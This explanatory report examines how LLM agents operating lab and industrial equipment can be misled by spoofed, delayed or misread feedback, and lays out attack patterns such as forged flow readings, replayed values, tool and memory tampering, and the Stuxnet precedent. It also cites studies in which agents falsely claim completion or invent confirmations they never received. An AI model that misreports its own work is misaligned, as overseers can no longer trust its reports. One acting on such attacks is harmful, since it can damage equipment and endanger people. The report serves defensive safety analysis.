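# Robustness of LLM agents to spoofed feedback when controlling physical equipment

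## How does an LLM agent operate physical equipment?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now run laboratory instruments, robot arms and factory machines. They do this as agents, which means they work in a loop of choosing an action, receiving a result and choosing the next action. When the action is physical, the result is feedback, meaning any report about the equipment that reaches the agent, such as a return code, a status message, a sensor reading or an image. The agent has no other information about what the equipment is doing.

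Feedback can be wrong because a sensor has failed, a network is slow, or someone has spoofed it. Spoofing means forging, altering, delaying or replaying feedback to misrepresent the state of the equipment. A replay presents genuine readings from an earlier time as current. An agent that acts on spoofed feedback may take a dangerous step before the equipment is ready for it. Robustness here means how well the agent and the hardware and software around it avoid that outcome.

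In a small installation, for example, an agent might control an electric heater and a pump that pushes coolant past it through a pipe. The agent has to start the pump, confirm a flow of at least 2 litres a minute, and then switch on the heater, because the heater overheats if no coolant is moving past it.

### From the model to the pump and back

The model produces only text. To start a pump, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a function and gives its settings. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the function and returns the result. The function passes the request to a driver, which the robotics reference page *Drivers* defines as a program that exchanges control signals and data with a piece of hardware. The driver translates "start pump" into the commands used by that make of pump. The pump's controller, usually a small computer inside the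 device, then switches current to the motor. The motor is the actuator, the part that turns an electrical signal into movement or some other physical change.

*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan proposal for describing experiments as code, includes some of the instructions at the hardware end of this chain. Its pump example clears an input buffer, writes a few bytes to a serial port and flushes the port. None of the lines shown reads a reply. If they run without an error, one can conclude only that the computer has probably sent the bytes.

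The reading travels in the opposite direction. A flow sensor in the pipe produces an electrical signal, electronics convert the signal to a number, the driver labels the number as a flow in litres a minute, and the harness adds the result to the model's input as text. The channel is this whole path, from the physical quantity through the sensor, network and software to the agent. Components along the channel do quite a lot of interpretation. For example, the code that Yang and colleagues print for a laboratory balance takes a line of characters from the device, picks out the number and treats the reading as stable unless the line contains a question mark. Software further up receives a mass and an entry marking it as stable.

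The model can receive very little information about the equipment. Strands Labs' *Hardware tools*, the documentation for a library that connects agents to robots, lists tools for cameras, calibration and arm movement, all of which return a status field and a piece of text. A false reading reaches the model in the same format as a true one, whether the error arose in the sensor or in the last line of software before the harness.

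*Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (Vriza, Prince and colleagues, 2025) describes a full chain of this kind that the team built at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. One of the instruments it operates is an X-ray nanoprobe, which scans materials with a very fine beam. One agent writes Python code, a second reviews it, and a third submits it to an executor, a program that runs the code on the instrument's own system. The code calls ready-made functions that drive the motors and detectors through EPICS, a control system for large scientific facilities. The executor then reports success or errors to the agents. Because of the radiation, nobody may be in the experiment room while the beam is on, so the instrument's human operators already depended on a remote channel before agents were introduced.

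Yang and colleagues point out that traditional laboratory safety assumes trained people in the room who can notice a leak or a machine behaving oddly. An agent that works from logs and a few sensor values lacks the evidence those people would pick up, and there may be nobody there to provide it.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Manufacturers use different commands for similar devices, so connecting each device to an agent has required custom work. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices. MHS grew out of a collaboration with HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists* that other companies' models can also use MHS,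 and that equipment without a programming interface cannot currently connect to it.

An MHS driver uses simple read and write commands, such as Anthropic's examples "get temperature" and "set temperature". In the coolant installation, the agent would write a new state to the pump, read the flow, and then write a new state to the heater. A successful write shows only that a setting has changed. Reads also need care, because many devices can report both the requested temperature and the temperature measured by a sensor, and only the measured one is evidence of the actual temperature.

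The driver also contains tags, which are plain-language notes about things the code does not show, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users write the tags themselves or answer an agent's questions about their equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file for the agent, which lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots* gives the example of a vendor that limits the speed and angles of a heavy arm. SiliconANGLE mentions a cap on laser strength in microscopy, because too much light damages some samples.

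Both of those limits restrict a setting on one device. The coolant installation needs a limit that allows heating only when a measurement from a different device permits it. It is unclear from Anthropic's announcement whether a reference file can express this. Some checks across devices seem possible. noze's *Model Hardware Standard* describes a pilot at Carnegie Mellon University in which the system blocked all movement when a plate was missing or a camera was disconnected. Even so, a limit that depends on a reading is unreliable if the reading is wrong.

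Agents can control MHS devices in three ways: through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to outside software and data; by typing commands at a command line; or by writing code files, which are programs that chain together commands for one or more devices. Anthropic recommends code files for long tasks and for operations that have to run faster than the model can reason. Slow reasoning is an old objection to letting language models control machines directly, although Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, thinks this and other limitations are starting to disappear.

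In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, looked at the result through a camera, and repeated this until it had worked out how the adjustments moved the beam. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser as a single command, with no reasoning between steps. Using a script is faster and more repeatable, but the model may no longer see the feedback from each step. For example, a script might start a coolant pump, wait ten seconds and switch on a heater without checking the coolant flow, and the model may see only one result after the script finishes. A better script would read the flow and stop if it fell below 2 litres a minute, but it would apply only that test and miss any suspicious pattern its author had not foreseen.

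The specification was not public at launch. On 29 August 2026, noze found no official repository, text of the standard, licence, conformance suite (tests of whether a driver follows the standard) or written security model. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* also reports no firm date for an open-source release. Anthropic's announcement still places that release after the preview, and no public text seems to have appeared since. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an MHS reading includes the time of measurement or any proof of which sensor produced it, both of which would matter a good deal for spoofed feedback.

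MHS has predecessors in SiLA 2, which has been used for laboratory instruments since 2018, and OPC UA, which does similar work in industry. According to noze, the new element in MHS is a device description written for a language model to read. Even with a common format, the meaning of a report can be unclear. OPC UA systems often express the quality of a reading as a numeric code, which Yang and colleagues note can be hard to interpret without the vendor's own key.

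### Four events that look alike

"The pump is on" could mean that the controller has accepted the command, the motor has started to turn, the start-up has finished, or coolant is flowing past the heater. Each of these situations has its own typical message.

| Event | What is true of the installation | Message that would report it |
|---|---|---|
| Command accepted | The pump's controller has received a valid start command | "OK", or a return code that means no error |
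| Action started | The motor has begun to turn | Status "running", or a motor speed above zero |
| Action finished | The motor has reached the speed that the agent requested | "Operation complete", or a measured speed equal to the requested one |
| Intended physical effect present | Coolant passes the heater at 2 litres a minute or more | A current reading from the flow sensor, for example 2.3 litres a minute |

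The message in the first row is an acknowledgement, which shows that the device received a command but not that the physical effect occurred. Devices differ in how clearly they separate the acknowledgement from the later events. Yang and colleagues describe instruments on which a command returns immediately, while a separate "operation complete" query makes the program wait until earlier commands have finished. A program that never sends the query has only the acknowledgement. An agent may not realise whether it has received an acknowledgement or confirmation of completion, particularly if a tool reports both as "success".

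If the connection times out, the program gets an error, but the error doesn't show whether the device carried out all, part or none of the command. A pump may be running even though the agent has received only a failure message.

The step from the third row to the fourth causes the most trouble, because a motor can run at exactly the requested speed while the coolant stands still. This can happen if a valve is closed, the reservoir is empty, or the coupling between motor and pump is broken. The message "operation complete" is still accurate about the motor. Heating and cooling equipment can also display a requested value that doesn't match the actual conditions. Yang and colleagues cite a manual's instruction to wait at least two hours after the display on an incubator, a temperature-controlled cabinet for growing cells, reaches the requested temperature, because the chamber takes that long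 to stabilise. They also warn that if an incubator's sensors drift out of calibration, it may keep showing the requested values while the real conditions move away from them.

A device can also complete the wrong action. The News International's *AI electron microscope* describes TEM Agent, a system at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which a language model runs an electron microscope by choosing from a list of approved actions. On its first attempt at tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from pictures of a sample at many angles, the agent changed the direction of the scan instead of the orientation of the sample, and the researchers had to explain the difference. The microscope presumably carried out the command it received, so a completion message would have been correct even though the images would have been useless for tomography.

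The fourth row also needs a qualification. A reading of 2.3 litres a minute is better evidence of flow than "OK" because it describes the flow itself, but the agent still receives it as a message, which could be wrong. The sensor may be stuck at an old value, or someone may have replaced the number before it reached the agent.

### Prerequisites and the order of steps

A prerequisite is a physical condition that must hold before a step may start. For example, coolant must be flowing at 2 litres a minute or more before the agent switches on the heater. A postcondition is the physical condition that a completed step should have brought about. Starting the pump should produce that same flow, so the postcondition of the pump step is the prerequisite of the heater step. The confirmation the agent receives between the two steps is only evidence of the flow, and the value of that evidence depends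 on the channel that carries it.

Out-of-order execution means carrying out a step while one of its prerequisites does not hold. This depends on the state of the equipment, so execution can be out of order even when the commands are in the right order. Suppose the pump needs eight seconds to fill the pipe. The agent sends the start command, receives "OK" after a fraction of a second, takes this as confirmation and switches on the heater one second after sending the command. The log shows the commands in the required order, but the heater runs without proper cooling for the next seven seconds, or until somebody intervenes if a valve is closed. The flow can also stop after a correct start, so a prerequisite like this one has to hold for as long as the heater is on.

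Independent verification and interlocks are two kinds of protection that do not rely on the agent's judgement. Independent verification is a check that the agent cannot change and that uses evidence from outside the channel being checked. An interlock is a mechanism outside the agent that prevents or stops an action when a required condition is not met. Many centrifuges, for example, will not spin with the lid open, whatever command the program sends. Other devices only raise an alarm, and the program has to respond. Yang and colleagues observe that manufacturers rarely document whether a device has an interlock or only an alarm. Someone who connects an agent to a heater may therefore have to test whether an interlock prevents the heater from running dry.

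### Why physical errors are different

Many physical actions cannot be undone, whereas a programmer can usually restore the previous version of a program and an administrator can often recover a damaged database from a backup. If a heater has run without coolant, switching it off stops further heating, but the metal stays hot for a while and any burned parts remain damaged. An arm that has struck a microscope can back away, but that does not repair the lens. Yang and colleagues list consumed reagents and contaminated wells, the small hollows that hold samples in a laboratory plate, among the results that no later command can undo. Isolating the agent's software from the rest of the computer does not help much either, as noze argues, because the damage comes from movements that the agent has permission to make. Repeating a command, the usual remedy for a lost network message, is also risky.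 If the connection fails just after an order to dispense 5 millilitres, a second order may put 10 millilitres in the tube. Software also has irreversible actions, such as payments and sent emails, so the difference is partly one of degree, but such actions make up most of a laboratory procedure.

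## How do agents decide that a step is finished?

An agent usually has to judge for itself whether a physical step is finished. It can use a return code, a status flag that it reads repeatedly, a sensor value, a camera image, the end of a fixed wait, or only the fact that it sent the command. The third column of the table gives the latest of four events (command accepted, action started, action finished, intended physical effect present) that each kind of evidence can show.

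| Evidence | In the coolant installation | Latest event it can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return code | The start function returns "no error" | Command accepted | That the motor turned |
| Polled status flag | The agent reads the pump's status every second until it changes to "running" or "complete" | Action started or action finished, depending on the flag | That coolant is moving |
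| Sensor value | The flow sensor gives 2.3 litres a minute | Intended physical effect present | That the reading is current and correct, and that the flow will last |
| Camera image | A picture of the pump and the pipe | Depends on what is in view | The rate of flow, and anything outside the picture |
| Fixed waiting time | Ten seconds pass after the start command | None | Whether anything happened during the wait |
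| Having issued the command | The agent's own record contains the start command | None | Whether the command reached the pump |

If a function never reads a reply from the device, as in Yang and colleagues' pump example, its return code means less than the table indicates. Other functions return only after the device finishes, so the same code covers the first three events. The agent can tell these cases apart only from the function's documentation or source code.

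Status flags can be out of date. If a pump's controller takes half a second to update its flag, a query sent immediately after a start command may return "complete" from the previous run. A program can avoid this error by waiting for the flag to change from "complete" before waiting for it to show "complete" again. Controllers also differ in what sets the flag. A simple pump may show "running" whenever it supplies current to the motor, with no sensor on the shaft to confirm that the motor turns.

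A flow reading is the most direct evidence of the six, but its value depends on where and when the sensor takes it. A sensor placed before a fork in the pipe measures some coolant that never reaches the heater. One reading of 2.3 litres a minute may reflect a brief surge while the pump pushes air out of the pipe, so several readings over ten seconds are better evidence of a steady flow.

Cameras can reveal things a flow sensor misses, such as a puddle under the pump, but they are worse at showing movement. Clear coolant in a clear pipe looks the same whether it is flowing or not, and a single picture of a paddle wheel doesn't show whether it is turning.

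A fixed wait gives an agent no information about the current run. For example, someone may estimate that a pump needs ten seconds to fill a pipe, but if a valve is closed, there will still be no flow after ten seconds. Waiting is a sensible way to choose when to take a reading, but it is a problem if the agent then skips the reading.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that relied on the last row of the table. The agent was booking a flight through a web browser in a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, two government-backed bodies that evaluate AI systems. It clicked the "Pay" button, and the tool's reply included a suggestion to take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, and then reported a payment confirmation that appears nowhere in the tool's output.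 A later snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, waited again, reported a reservation page it had never received, and entered two flights in the user's calendar as confirmed.

Nobody was attacking that agent, and its tools had not given it false information. An agent that behaved the same way with a pump and a heater would start the pump, wait, and then turn on the heater as if it had received a flow reading, when none had arrived. Baek and colleagues don't report how often this failure occurs, so the case shows only that it happens.

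### False completion claims in RUIBench

Many tests of robot agents record whether a task succeeded, but not whether the agent judged the outcome correctly. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RUIBench*, recorded both. Their team at the National University of Singapore wanted to know how the commands available to an agent affect its control of a robot. They built 30 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms, in five groups of six:

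- tasks that need general knowledge, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle
- tasks that follow an example, such as building a house from a picture
- tasks that need exploration, such as finding a fake coin with a balance
- tasks with time pressure, such as the game Simon Says
- tasks that need precise contact, such as inserting a graphics card

Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-6 Astra), attempted all of them. Each agent used 13 interfaces. Six ways of expressing a movement, ranging from joint angles to whole operations such as "pick", gave twelve of these, because the agent could issue each kind of command either one at a time or inside a short program. The thirteenth let the agent choose freely among the other twelve.

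The agents received camera images with depth measurements and readings of the robot's own state. The scene kept changing while they reasoned, for a fixed 8 seconds per reply. An episode ended only when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of turns or time, even if it had already reached the goal. A separate program then determined success from the recorded positions of the objects, and the agent never saw the result.

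Across all simulation runs, Claude Code succeeded in 70.1% of episodes and Codex in 72.2%. Bai and colleagues analysed completion claims for one layout of each task, a total of 390 episodes per agent.

| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
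| False claims that a fresh judge recognised from the final images (23 tasks) | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Claims made without another observation (23 tasks) | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The third row covers 96 of Claude Code's 117 failures and 78 of Codex's 110. The agents declared nearly every episode complete, so a completion claim was weak evidence of success. Claude Code succeeded in 70% of these episodes overall and in 74% of those it declared complete. For Codex, the rates were 72% and 78%.

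Poor images explain only a small part of these false claims. Bai and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge each claim from the task instruction, a hint and the last camera images the agent had received before making it, without the agent's earlier reasoning or actions. The judge recognised most of the false claims while accepting 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's. Codex's false claims had come from the same model, so the model was evidently able to interpret the images. A long record of its own plans and actions probably made it less likely to use them.

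The agents made most of these claims without another observation, though they may still have had recent images, because the harness returned new ones after every reply that moved an arm. In one episode, Codex had to stand dominoes in a row leading to a bell. Its closing message mentioned that a domino had fallen but declared the task complete. The judge, looking at the same images, pointed out that the row was broken.

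The judge's results may not carry over well to a coolant pump. Bai and colleagues excluded seven tasks, one because neither agent succeeded at it and six because a final image does not clearly show the outcome, such as whether the robot played the right tune or identified an acid. The flow of coolant through a pipe is also hard to see in an image, so a second look at an image would probably help less than a second sensor reading.

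These rates also come from simulation. On a real robot arm, over five tasks and 650 episodes, success fell to 39.4% for Claude Code and 56.9% for Codex. The paper gives no rate of false claims for those episodes, but it describes one such claim. A program written by Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and the agent declared the task complete after five replies. Only the first domino fell, and it fell sideways. On the same layout, Claude Code succeeded in 27 replies when it moved the arm one action at a time.

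### Why successful actions can leave a task unfinished

An obvious remedy is to check each action as it happens. Bai and colleagues checked every grasp and placement automatically, using the robot's state and camera measurements. The checks agreed with 88.6% of 149 human-verified labels, with higher agreement on grasps (97.3%) than on placements (80.0%). The team then ran 60 episodes without the checks, 60 in which the agent received reports of failed actions, and 60 in which the system also retried those actions automatically.

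Without checks, 14 of 16 failed episodes (87.5%) ended with the agent claiming completion. The figure was 13 of 16 (81.2%) with reports and 15 of 20 (75.0%) with retries. Retries produced one more false claim than no checks, and the percentage fell only because more episodes failed. Overall success was 73.3% both without checks and with reports, and 66.7% with retries. Only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp. With so few episodes, these differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a large benefit.

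A task can fail even when every step passes its check, mainly because the checks test the wrong condition. A placement check can confirm that a domino stands where the agent put it, but not that the agent chose a good position, so three dominoes can pass this check and still be too far apart to knock each other over. A later action can also undo an earlier one, for instance if the arm knocks over a domino that has already passed its check. Some tasks also have rules that apply throughout. In the Tower of Hanoi, a robot that executes a move perfectly still fails the task if the move is illegal.

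The coolant installation could fail in the same way. Suppose the agent starts the pump, reads a flow of 2.3 litres a minute, opens a valve to a second cooling loop, confirms that the valve is open, and switches on the heater. Every action has passed its check, but the second loop may now take half of the coolant, leaving little more than 1 litre a minute for the heater. To catch this, the agent would have to measure the flow at the heater again after opening the valve, and keep measuring it during heating.

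Bai and colleagues compared three ways of working on three of the interfaces, with 90 episodes per method. Claude Code succeeded in 57.8% of episodes when it issued one action at a time, 65.6% when it sent a sequence of actions and saw the results only at the end, and 75.6% when it wrote programs that could make observations and change course. False completion claims fell from 27 to 24 to 19 because there were fewer failures, but the share of failures that ended in such a claim rose from 71.1% to 77.4% to 86.4%.

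### Unchecked results in software and research

Agents that work only with software make similar mistakes, and there is more evidence about them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false statements by coding agents about their own work. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated success. In the largest group, with 110 claims, the agent presented a task as complete although some requirements were unfinished. In another 56 claims, the agent inferred a further outcome from an intermediate result. One agent said that a program would start normally, although its test had not run the services the program used. An agent makes the same kind of inference when it concludes that coolant is flowing because the motor is running.

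Agents can make false reports even when the task is easy and they have the tools they need. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files that were small enough for each model to take in at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent finished by explicitly claiming to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it finished without mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

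When several agents share control of equipment, the agent running the heater may know about the flow only from the report of the agent running the pump. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines a "false success" as a completion claim that contradicts the state of the system. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false successes made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Some of these agents had only read the data they were supposed to change. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success because the agents declared completion after very little exploration. Language models acting as judges often accepted the claims because they took a confident closing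 message as evidence. The judge in RUIBench received only the instruction, the hint and the images, which may help explain why it did better.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed agents that carry out computational research and found that much of the software between an agent and its tools does not check that a call did what the agent claims. This software commonly checks the form of a request, rejecting a missing setting or text where a number belongs, but it rarely checks whether the tool ran or whether the agent read the result correctly. An agent may therefore accept an old stored result as new, or treat a minor error code as success. A separate component that summarises tool output can make this worse by turning an odd result into ordinary prose. Some models skip the call and write a plausible result themselves.

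The survey assesses tool calls qualitatively and does not estimate how many research agents accept results unchecked. It cites one small audit, EviBound, in which an agent governed only by written instructions claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but the audit could verify none of these claims. According to Ding and colleagues, claimed and verified success matched only when the system itself enforced verification.

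### What this means for an attacker

In all of these cases the agents failed without an adversary, and in many of them the input already contained evidence of the failure. An attacker therefore needs less deception. If an agent treats "OK" from the pump as proof of flow, someone who wants the heater to run dry can close a valve without altering the message. This isn't strictly spoofed feedback, because the "OK" is genuine and the agent misinterprets it. An agent that relies on a ten-second wait is just as easy to mislead.

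An agent that reads the flow sensor is harder to fool, but perhaps not by much. The attacker has to replace one number, or withhold the reading that would have revealed the problem and rely on the agent to continue without it, as the flight-booking agent did. The attacker needs a more elaborate forgery only if the agent, or something outside it, takes repeated readings and compares them with other evidence. Otherwise, the attacker often only has to avoid contradicting what the agent already assumes.

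## How does false feedback lead to a step out of order?

Let x(t) be the true state of the installation at time t, including the pump's speed, the positions of the valves, the flow past the heater and the heater's temperature. The agent has only y(t), all the reports that have reached it by time t.

Let P_k be the prerequisite of step k. For the heating step, P_k(x(t)) is true if the flow past the heater at time t is at least 2 litres a minute. The agent starts step k when it concludes from y(t) that P_k holds. Execution is out of order if P_k(x(t)) is false at any time during the step.

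That last condition does not depend on the agent's reasoning, so an agent can reason correctly from its reports and still fail. The heater command is the same text whether the pipe is full or empty. In their survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that identical actions can have very different consequences in different physical states, so checking an action once before execution is not enough. They mention agents that activate tools in an unsafe sequence because an assumption about the environment no longer holds.

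*ToolHazard* (2026), a paper on hostile test environments for agents, uses a similar model with state variables, rules for how actions change them, and an observation after each action. Its attacker plants an instruction where the agent will read it, whereas an attacker who spoofs feedback only has to make the observation y misleading about the state x.

### Four patterns

The timelines below use the coolant installation, in which the pipe takes about eight seconds to fill.

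The simplest pattern is a forged completion. Someone has left a valve closed, and the attacker replaces the flow reading.

| Time | True state | Report | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Pump off, valve closed | None | Starts the pump |
| 10 s | Motor running, flow 0 | Flow 2.3 litres a minute (forged) | Switches on the heater |
| 11 s | Heater on, flow 0 | Flow 2.3 litres a minute (forged) | Leaves the heater on |

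This agent followed the procedure by waiting for the pipe to fill, reading the flow instead of relying on an acknowledgement, and comparing the reading with the limit. The attacker has to forge every reading the agent takes, because one genuine value would reveal the fault.

A prerequisite can also disappear after the agent has properly confirmed it.

| Time | True state | Report | Agent's action |
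|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Flow 2.3 litres a minute | Flow 2.3 litres a minute (genuine) | Switches on the heater |
| 60 s | Valve closes, flow falls to 0 | Flow 2.3 litres a minute (forged) | Leaves the heater on |
| 90 s | Heater overheating, flow 0 | Flow 2.3 litres a minute (forged) | Leaves the heater on |

Here the agent never sends a wrong command. The log shows a genuine confirmation followed by a correct start, but 50 seconds later the agent fails to switch the heater off when it should. If the procedure checks the flow only once, the attacker doesn't need to forge anything. The flow can also be lost between the reading and the heater command, a gap that may last several seconds if the model reasons before it acts.

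In the third pattern, the agent receives a forged fault message although the heater and pump are both working.

| Time | True state | Report | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | Heater on, flow 2.3 litres a minute | Pump fault, flow 0 (forged) | Stops the pump to clear the fault |
| 62 s | Heater on, flow 0 | Pump stopped, flow 0 (genuine) | Restarts the pump |
| 63–71 s | Heater on, pipe refilling | Flow below 2 litres a minute (genuine) | Waits for the flow to recover |

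Stopping the pump is safe only when no hot heater depends on its flow. The agent believes that the flow has already stopped, so stopping the pump appears harmless. A better procedure would switch off the heater first. The forged fault would then mostly waste time, although the heater would still be hot when the agent stopped the pump. A forged failure, like a lost connection, can also make an agent repeat a dispensing command and double the dose.

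The last pattern needs no false number at all, only a late one that the agent credits to the wrong step.

| Time | True state | Report | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | First run, flow 2.3 litres a minute | None, because the reply is late | Asks for the flow |
| 15 s | First run, flow 2.3 litres a minute | None | Gives up and stops the pump |
| 40 s | Second run, valve now closed, flow 0 | None | Starts the pump |
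| 50 s | Second run, flow 0 | Flow 2.3 litres a minute (genuine, from 10 s) | Asks for the flow, takes the old reply as the answer, switches on the heater |

An attacker can cause a reply to be matched to the wrong request by holding back one message, and a slow network can do the same by accident. This happens only if nothing links each reply to its request. A harness normally matches each result to the tool call that produced it, but the driver underneath may read whichever line arrives next from the device. Clearing the input buffer first, as Yang and colleagues' pump code does, removes an old reply that is already waiting, but not one that arrives a moment later.

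### Where an attacker can change a report

All four patterns require control of some part of the path to the agent. The table follows that path from the pipe to the model's input. A message broker is a program that passes messages from devices to other software. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, for example through MCP.

| Place | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
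| Surroundings of the sensor | Uses heat, sound, magnetism or radio waves to make the sensor respond to something other than the flow | Physical proximity, but no password |
| Sensor | Replaces it, recalibrates it or changes its software | Hands-on access or a maintenance connection |
| Network or message broker | Alters, delays or adds messages | A position on the network or an account on the broker |
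| Driver or tool server | Changes the code that turns a device's reply into a tool result | Permission to change that software, or a user who installs the attacker's version |
| Stored log or memory | Inserts a false record, such as a flow check that never took place | Write access, or in some systems only the ability to send the agent messages |
| Another agent's message | Causes a second agent to pass on a false report | Control of the second agent or of something it reads |

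Where the attacker inserts the false value matters because everything further along the path repeats it. If the attacker spoofs the flow sensor, the pump's display, the log and the agent may all show 2.3 litres a minute. If the attacker changes only the driver, the pump's display still shows zero, and a person standing next to it could notice.

*RIPA* (2026) traces a false value through a robot that a language model controls. The robot's range sensor supplies 360 distances. An ordinary program sorts them into eight directions, keeps the shortest distance in each, and describes the result in words. Another program puts this description, as the robot's current state, into the system prompt, the part of the model's input that usually holds the developer's instructions. In one variant, to make the robot turn left, the attacker spoofs readings that show an obstacle 0.3 metres ahead and 3.5 metres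 free in every other direction. The robot's own software then writes the false statement into the prompt, so the attacker never edits the prompt directly.

Many robots and instruments send their readings to a model on a distant server. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes attackers on this connection who alter the outgoing sensor data, and others who alter the commands that come back. An attacker who can do both could stop the pump while the agent continues to receive normal flow readings.

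According to *MalTool* (2026), an attack through a tool requires that a user installs the tool, the agent selects it, and its code contains the harmful behaviour. The paper concerns general-purpose agents, which may choose among many tools. In a small laboratory with a single tool for reading the flow, the agent selects that tool nearly automatically, so the attacker mainly has to get a malicious tool installed or alter the existing one.

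An attacker can exploit stored records because the agent may consult them long after the attacker has left. *From Storage to Steering* (2026), on attacks through agents' memory, cites work in which attackers inserted false memories using only queries. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan warn that a compromise can persist in an agent's conversation history and spread to other agents. In the coolant installation, a heater agent that resumes work after a pause might find a false note that the flow check has passed and never ask for a new reading.

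Much security research leaves out some of these places. ToolHazard and *Prompt Flow Integrity*, a defence described below, both assume that the attacker cannot alter the tools themselves. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, consider attackers who compromise tool outputs. They criticise standard evaluations for measuring whether agents use tools correctly while leaving out the question "what if the tools lie". But their own attacks use poisoned search results and invented references, and do not involve instruments.

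### Why filters for instructions miss false data

Research on hostile tool results has focused on injected instructions, where an attacker hides a command in an email or a web page. The agent reads the command while working and obeys it as if the user had written it. False data contains a misstated fact rather than a command, and the agent does what would have been right if the fact were true.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) distinguishes injected instructions from false data and compares them to two older kinds of software attack. Injected instructions resemble code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run foreign code. False data resembles a data-only attack, which changes the values a program uses but not its code. Conventional computers can block much code injection by not executing memory that holds data. A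 language model has no such boundary, since everything in its input can influence its next action.

False data gives an attacker less freedom than an injected instruction, which can direct the agent to take any action it has a tool for. A forged flow reading can only push the agent along a path already in its procedure, so the attacker has to know or guess that a flow above 2 litres a minute leads to heating. However, the attack leaves very little for existing defences to detect.

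Some of these defences work on the model's instructions. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) describes three: telling the agent to disregard any commands in tool results, putting markers around each result to distinguish it from the user's words, and repeating the user's request after each result. An agent with all three defences still has to use the flow reading, because the user asked it to confirm the flow. The same paper describes a check that blocks tool calls that do not contribute to the user's task. This check would let the agent switch on the heater, because doing so contributes to the task.

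Other defences examine the tool result before the agent receives it. *PromptArmor* (2025) looks for embedded instructions and removes them. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) keeps only the data the agent needs, in the expected format and within logical limits, and strips out words that trigger actions. Such limits could reject a flow of −3 or 4,000 litres a minute, but a forged value of 2.3 satisfies them.

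A better detector of the same kind would not solve this. If a forged message matches a genuine one character for character, a detector that looks only at the message must classify both the same way, so it can reject the forgery only by also rejecting the true reading on every normal run. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates such detectors, counts a task as blocked if the detector flags even one harmless tool result. By that measure, a detector that flagged normal flow readings would block every heating run. Telling the two messages apart requires other evidence, such as the time of measurement, proof of origin or a reading from a different sensor.

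*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a closer problem, "judgment manipulation", in which data influences an agent's decision without the agent mistaking it for a command. The paper proposes that a decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data and should not change when an attacker alters irrelevant content. This would help if someone added a reassuring comment beside the flow reading, but not if they falsified the reading itself, because the reading is the most relevant content and the decision to heat ought to depend on it.

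Kim and colleagues' defence separates trusted from untrusted data and limits what the untrusted data can influence. To apply it to the coolant installation, somebody would have to classify the flow sensor as trusted or untrusted. If the sensor is trusted, a forged reading gets past the defence. Otherwise, the reading cannot justify switching on the heater, and the agent needs other evidence before it can do its job. Requiring other evidence may be right for a dangerous step, but it leaves open where that evidence would come from.

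### Stuxnet and later research

Attackers used false feedback against human operators of industrial equipment long before language models controlled any. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers of uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes a version that recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The operators' screens and the alarm software both received the old values. This follows the pattern of a hidden loss, but with recorded values instead of invented ones.

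A recording does not react when an operator changes something, but researchers have since shown how to generate readings that do. In *Hey, My Malware Knows Physics!*, Garcia, Brasser and colleagues (2017) built malware for an industrial controller and demonstrated it on a power-grid testbed. The malware calculated what the sensors should show if the equipment were obeying the operator, and reported those values while making the equipment do something else. Under such an attack, an agent that tested the flow sensor by slowing the pump would see the reading fall as expected.

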